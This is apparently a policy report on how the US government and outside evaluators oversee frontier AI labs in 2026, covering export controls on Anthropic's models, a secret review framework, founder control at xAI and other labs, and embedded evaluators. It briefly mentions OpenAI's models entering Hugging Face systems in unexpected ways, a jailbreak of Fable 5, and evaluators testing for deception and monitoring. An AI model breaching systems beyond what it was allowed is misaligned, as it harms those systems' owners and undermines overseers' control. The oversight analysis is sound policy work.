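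The department's best reply is probably that access would leak some of the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak because the rules on deemed exports exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

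The law scholar Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic, calling the legal authority plausible but the facts murky in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Under one theory he raised, a model's individual answers could be controlled technology if they help someone build a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers.

Anthropic did not sue, but Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with staff in Canada who had lost access, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls a week later, and there appears to be no public ruling.

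A founder could therefore challenge a similar order with respectable arguments and might persuade a judge to suspend it quickly. Ignoring the order would be much riskier, even for a billionaire, because wilfully breaking export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison under the 2018 Act.

### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

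In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. The department reserved the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed, Baran reported.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extremely strong. Anthropic promised government testers computing power for their research, staff to work alongside them, and earlier access to its most capable models.

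The halt lasted 18 days, but it gave the government a continuing role in Anthropic's releases. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", the Miami Herald reported.

### GPT-5.6 and voluntary review

Officially, labs do not need government approval to release a model. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order lets labs volunteer an unreleased model for up to 30 days of security review, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have required clearance without a statute authorizing it.

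OpenAI did not appear to limit its next release voluntarily. On 25 June, Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to a report quoted in thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release the model to a small group of users whose names it had shared with the government. It described this as a short-term step, and Altman said it was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI released the model more widely in July.

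OpenAI gave in to a request, probably because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. No export order against OpenAI is publicly known. After the Anthropic order, one person familiar with the matter told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House". An administration official said that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

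The executive order told security agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a framework for deciding which models qualify for review (Reddy, 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

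Two days later Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. A source told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by 9 September the largest companies had read it, but most developers of open models had not. A coalition from the left and the right was asking for it to be published.

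The White House had still not published the framework on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covers. There is no sign that the White House has published it since.

The government could publish the score that triggers a review while keeping the test questions secret, since a published hacking test could show an attacker what to aim for. Without a public threshold, smaller labs cannot plan for a review, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat every lab alike.

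### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on the companies' internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials met the signatories, including SpaceX, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, on 3 December and set dates for the first steps.

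By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce how it will stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and an independent committee of its board should have met to review compliance.

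These commitments come closer to covering training and internal deployment than the export order did, but nobody can enforce them in court. They would also do little to restrain a controlling founder. At SpaceX, Musk can choose every director who might sit on the committee, and the company hires the auditor. Neither the committee nor the auditor has any publicly known power to stop a training run.

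### Whether the power reaches training and internal use

The June order restricted internal deployment by accident. Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even for research, until Lutnick exempted them from the Mythos restrictions two weeks later. American employees and lawful permanent residents could keep using both models, and the order did not forbid any training.

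Commerce could probably go further. On a broad reading of the letter, foreign staff who develop or maintain AI systems might also need licences, according to Mayer Brown. The legal case for restricting them would be stronger than for restricting ordinary users, because engineers who handle a model's weights receive the technology itself, as Harvard Law Review notes.

Suppose again that a training run normally uses 40 specialists and needs at least 20. If 24 of them are foreign nationals without permanent residence, an order against them leaves 16 and the run stops. If the order covers only 15, 25 remain and the run can continue. An export order could stop some runs but not others, and a founder who expected such an order could change who worked on the run.

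The government would also need a warning. Officials learned about the Fable 5 jailbreak from companies that could test the model because it was already on sale. Outsiders cannot test a model during training. The voluntary review covers models that a lab intends to release, so a founder who kept a model for internal use would have no reason to submit it.

Andrew Curran, a commentator quoted by thezvi, expected the new policy to widen the gap between labs' private models and public ones, because it slows releases but not training. If so, outsiders would learn less about the most dangerous models, and more of the risk would come from internal deployment.

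Publishing the weights could also put a model beyond government control. Export rules generally exempt widely available software, and Axios reported that the unpublished framework expressly exempts open models after release. The letter arrived three days after Fable 5 went on sale, which would have been too late if Anthropic had published the weights.

### Whether Grok has been through the same review

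Musk spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024 and led the administration's cost-cutting effort in early 2025. The two men fell out in public that summer and later made up. There is no public record that officials reviewed a Grok model before its release, approved its customers or asked SpaceX to delay it.

Grok may still have been reviewed, because such reviews and "is informed" letters can stay private. It may also have fallen below the threshold. In June an administration official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar Mythos set.

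The government is also one of Grok's customers. On 31 August the Defense Department began offering its staff Grok for Government, on a platform that more than 1.7 million people had used, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. The department had accredited it to handle sensitive unclassified information, but that accreditation covers data security, not whether the model is dangerous.

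Anthropic's relations with the administration were much worse. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Anthropic is challenging in court (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Some observers therefore saw the export order as punishment.

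The restrictions on GPT-5.6 weaken that explanation, since the administration had no such feud with OpenAI, but they do not show that SpaceX would get the same treatment. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials left Grok alone because it was less capable, because they reviewed it in private, or because of who owns it.

### Needed oversight or arbitrary licensing

Supporters of intervention can point out that, outside Anthropic, only the government could have withdrawn Fable 5 that week. Transformer, though critical of the order, agrees that private companies should not decide alone what risks society bears. Anthropic itself wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would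 not have issued the order if Anthropic had paused access or fixed the problem instead of dismissing it.

The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic's own publicity. According to Kahn, he wrote on X that the company had supplied the legal case against itself by describing its product as a weapon.

The main objection is to how officials made the decision. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none was required to. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was far too low a bar for such an order, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak and the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

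The shutdown also took a tool away from people who protect computer systems, and more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected publicly. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint that the government has enormous power but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a flawed emergency power is better than none while Congress writes a proper one. The June order is a reasonable argument for having some such power, because waiting for a statute would have meant no outside veto. But the power is discretionary, which is a particular weakness when a founder controls the lab. The president might spare a dangerous model because he is on good terms with its founder, or block a safe one because they have quarrelled.

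Several proposals would let the government keep its power to halt a release but limit its discretion in using it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* would have CAISI examine models and let the export bureau restrict a model only after CAISI issues a written finding. Congress would also set a standard of evidence for emergency action against a widely used product. CAISI would first need more money and a confirmed director. The paper warns that labs may stop sharing information if that information can trigger a ban, so the threshold for review should not depend on what they volunteer.

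War on the Rocks published a proposal for a new statutory agency with its own emergency powers and protection against capture by the companies it reviews. Either design could make it harder to use an order as a favour or a punishment. But to stop a training run or internal deployment, the agency would also need a legal right to see models before a lab offers them to anyone.

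## xAI, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence: what outsiders can find out about who decides

Outsiders who want to stop a training run need to know who is about to approve it. Listed companies must publish a good deal about who controls them, but private ones can withhold most of that information. Elon Musk's xAI became part of a listed company in June 2026, when its parent company, SpaceX, sold shares to the public. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab is still private, as is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded in June 2024, shortly after he left OpenAI.

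### Six questions about three labs

In the table, "disclosed" means the answer is public, either from the lab or in an official record, and "leaked" means journalists got it from private documents. "Unknown" means no public account appears to exist.

| Question | xAI, inside SpaceX | Thinking Machines Lab | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who are the directors? | Disclosed in SpaceX's prospectus | Leaked for Murati, otherwise unknown | Unknown |
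| Who holds the votes? | Disclosed: Musk has about 82 per cent | Leaked: Murati can outvote the rest of the board | Unknown |
| What is the legal form? | Disclosed: part of an ordinary Texas corporation | Disclosed: a public benefit corporation | Disclosed that it is a corporation; unknown whether it has a public benefit purpose |
| What is in its safety framework? | Disclosed | Unknown: none published | Unknown: none published |
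| Who approves a training run or release? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Has anyone used a power to stop one? | Disclosed that xAI restricted Grok's image tool after release, otherwise unknown | Disclosed that the lab held back one model's weights for outside tests, otherwise unknown | Unknown |

None of the three labs has told the public who approves a training run. Musk has enough votes to win a dispute at SpaceX, but that doesn't show who makes the routine decisions. He may approve every large run himself, or he may leave that to the head of pretraining and hear about it later. An engineer who objected would have to persuade only Musk in the first case, but both Musk and the head of pretraining in the second.

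Safe Superintelligence may not be under founder control. Sutskever became chief executive in July 2025, after his co-founder Daniel Gross left. That means he runs the company, but not necessarily that he can outvote the investors who put in about $3 billion. They may have a board majority, the usual protective provisions, or very little power.

### What each kind of record contains

Anyone can order a copy of a company's charter from the state where it incorporated. The charter sets out the classes of shares, the votes each class carries, how each class elects directors and, usually, the investors' protective provisions. Delaware requires a company to state in its charter if some directors have more votes than others. If Thinking Machines is a Delaware company and Murati still has the extra board votes described in the leak, its current charter would show them. It would not show how many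 shares each person owns, so outsiders could not tell from it whether she also controls the shareholder vote.

Delaware companies must also name their directors in an annual report to the state, so some of the answers missing from the table may be in state files that nobody has looked up.

Shareholder agreements, including the voting agreement that settles who nominates each director, normally stay private. The details of Travis Kalanick's rights over Uber's board came out largely because Benchmark sued him. Since Delaware changed its law in 2024, a lab could use a private contract to give an investor a veto over training runs, or its founder a veto over the board, without amending its public charter.

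When a company sells shares privately in the United States, it often files a short notice, called Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The form lists the directors and executive officers, the amount the company wants to raise, the amount it has raised and the number of investors, but not the investors' votes or vetoes. In late 2023 xAI disclosed that it planned to raise at least $1 billion, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Outsiders did not learn from this who would control the company after the round. Companies can also use an exemption that requires no notice, so a missing form does not mean that no one invested.

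Court files can reveal much more, but mostly about the matter in dispute. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought out Sutskever's memo about Sam Altman and detailed testimony about how the board came to dismiss Altman, but apparently very little about how Sutskever's own company, Safe Superintelligence, decides what to train. Court files can also contain errors, such as an incorrect statement about xAI's legal form.

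### How xAI gave up its public benefit status

According to Nevada's business portal, SilverFlume (2023), X.AI Corp. was formed on 9 March 2023. One of its first filings was an initial list, the form on which a Nevada company names its officers and directors. Reporters found the company through these records in April and wrote that Musk was its only listed director. Outsiders could therefore answer the first question in the table from a state filing three months before Musk announced the company.

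xAI was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its effect on society and the environment every year, and to publish a report. Experts cited in a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's coverage said xAI never published the expected reports.

xAI ended this status in May 2024, according to the state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. xAI made no announcement. A year later, on 5 May 2025, Fortune (2025) still named xAI as one of the AI companies with public benefit status. That same month one of Musk's lawyers described xAI that way in a court filing against OpenAI.

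Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, found the Nevada filings, and CNBC reported on them in August 2025, about 15 months after the change. Nobody had hidden the document, but states do not announce charter amendments, so outsiders learn of them only if they keep checking. A group monitoring private labs could order their charters every few months at little cost.

Dropping its benefit status probably made little difference to who could stop a training run at xAI. Outsiders could not have used that status to block one, and Musk controlled the company before and after the change. The most useful part for the public was the yearly report, which xAI had apparently not been publishing.

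### What SpaceX's prospectus added and left out

SpaceX's prospectus described Musk's control of the votes and the board, which xAI did not have to disclose as a private company. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so companies write these statements carefully. But securities law did not require SpaceX to name the person who approves a Grok training run, and nobody appears to have published that name.

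On 16 June, four days after the listing, SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds with ties to trade unions, complained to the SEC about omissions in SpaceX's disclosures. Its main objection concerned the section on events after the end of the accounting period. The section covered SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February but not the departure of most of xAI's co-founders over the following weeks, Bloomberg reported. It also left out Musk's post in March that xAI needed rebuilding.

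SOC argued that these events could have reduced the value of xAI, which SpaceX had bought in a deal valuing it at $250 billion. Accounting rules can require a company to test an asset for impairment when the amount it could recover from the asset may have fallen significantly and unexpectedly. SOC found no sign in the filing that SpaceX had considered such a test.

SpaceX did warn investors that combining businesses is difficult and that its AI work involved continuing "changes in personnel" and reorganisation. It could also argue that investors already knew about the departures from the press. SOC was not neutral, since it owned no SpaceX shares and had criticised the company's governance before the listing, but its factual claim is easy to check. A general warning about personnel is a poor substitute for telling investors that most of the founders have gone. The SEC declined to comment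 and does not appear to have made a public finding on the complaint.

The omission also matters for safety because Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining and was among those who left, was one of the few people in a position to refuse to carry out a run. Anyone relying on the prospectus would not have known he had gone. As a listed company, SpaceX must now report within four business days when a director or one of its most senior officers leaves, but that rule does not normally cover the head of an AI research team.

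After its staff review a company's filing, the SEC also publishes their questions and the company's answers. Outsiders learned from these letters that the staff had asked why SpaceX had not filed its lease with Anthropic. SOC told the SEC that it was waiting for the same correspondence to find out whether anyone had asked about impairment.

### What the ratings measure

Independent groups compare the rules that labs publish. The most detailed comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), covers the 12 companies that had published safety frameworks, including xAI. Neither Thinking Machines nor Safe Superintelligence had published one. The researchers, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a supporting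 quotation and their reasons for each score.

The overall scores were low, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. On governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, the median was 20 per cent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent. This gap was wider than for any other part of the frameworks. The researchers suggest that companies could close it more easily than the other gaps, since other industries already know how to organise risk governance.

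Two of the governance scores bear directly on who could stop a founder. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. For serious steps such as pausing development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider", and Stelling and colleagues could not tell who would make the final decision or who could veto it.

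xAI's framework of August 2025 has the same weakness. It provides for "risk owners" for dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It does not name them or explain whether they could refuse an instruction from Musk.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than published frameworks. For the summer 2026 edition, which the institute still listed as current in early December, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories, including governance and accountability. They used public information and whatever the companies supplied. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got an A in any category, according to AFP's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Meta rose two places to fourth, while xAI fell three places to seventh. xAI had not answered the institute's survey, which may partly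 explain its rank.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. In the 2025 edition the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. xAI and the image company Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14, while IBM scored 95. Most of the indicators concern training data, computing power, and how people use the models, so a lab could score very well without disclosing who approves its releases.

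A more basic limit of rating published text is that a company's documents may not match its practice, as Stelling and colleagues caution. They also note that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A lab could score highly by writing that its chief risk officer must approve every release, even if the founder could dismiss that officer at any time, while a lab with a cautious founder and no published rules would score nothing. For a founder-controlled lab, a framework score is therefore best read together with the charter, which shows whether the founder can remove the people the framework relies on.

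The ratings can still show when a lab weakens its promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had made their commitments vaguer over time without clear justification. SB 53's requirement to explain material changes should make such changes easier to notice at xAI, but it won't apply to Thinking Machines or Safe Superintelligence while their revenue is too low.

### Who has promised to let evaluators in

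Evaluators who work inside a lab could find out what its published rules leave out. Early in the year, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. Labs began to promise this kind of assessment after the summer's security incidents.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI and promised the evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Musk backed Amodei's call to slow development, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, but xAI does not appear to have pledged to embed evaluators.

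xAI has made only the looser promise of an outside auditor or evaluator in September's White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) does not list Thinking Machines or Safe Superintelligence among the signatories. An auditor could meet the terms of the accord by reviewing documents, without ever watching a training run or talking to the people who work on it.

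### What the labs have done since

On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is to test models and their safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators could speak to staff and follow the decisions that govern how it builds and deploys models. That access could show who approves a training run. Anthropic also admitted that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

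Faculty's independence is open to question. Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work, and Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab from inside while doing other significant business with it.

The labs and the evaluators also disagreed about publication. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings without editorial control. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this was not true of all its talks. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it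 kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

That distinction may be hard to maintain, because the details a lab considers secret are often the ones that show how risky a model is.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

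The terms of Transluce's access to OpenAI fall well short of what Altman promised. The nonprofit explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs.

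Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public will therefore learn least about internal deployment, which is already the hardest of the four decisions to see from outside.

Apollo has six people and four months. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Such conversations would probably be how Apollo learned who really approves a run, because a company's written procedure may differ from what happens under pressure.

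Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Staff may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. SB 53's whistleblower protection probably does not cover what staff tell an outside evaluator.

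Even limited access has given outsiders information that no filing would contain. In November METR published a report on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, and the findings led to calls for new regulation, NPR reported. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach were more rushed. They spent six days on site in total and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they considered worse than their own, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

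None of these evaluators can halt a run, so their influence depends on who reads their findings. Transluce will give its unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's management. A similar committee at SpaceX would consist of directors Musk can replace. An evaluator at a founder-controlled lab would need permission to send the unredacted report to someone outside the company. In California, the recipient could be the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives labs' confidential risk summaries.
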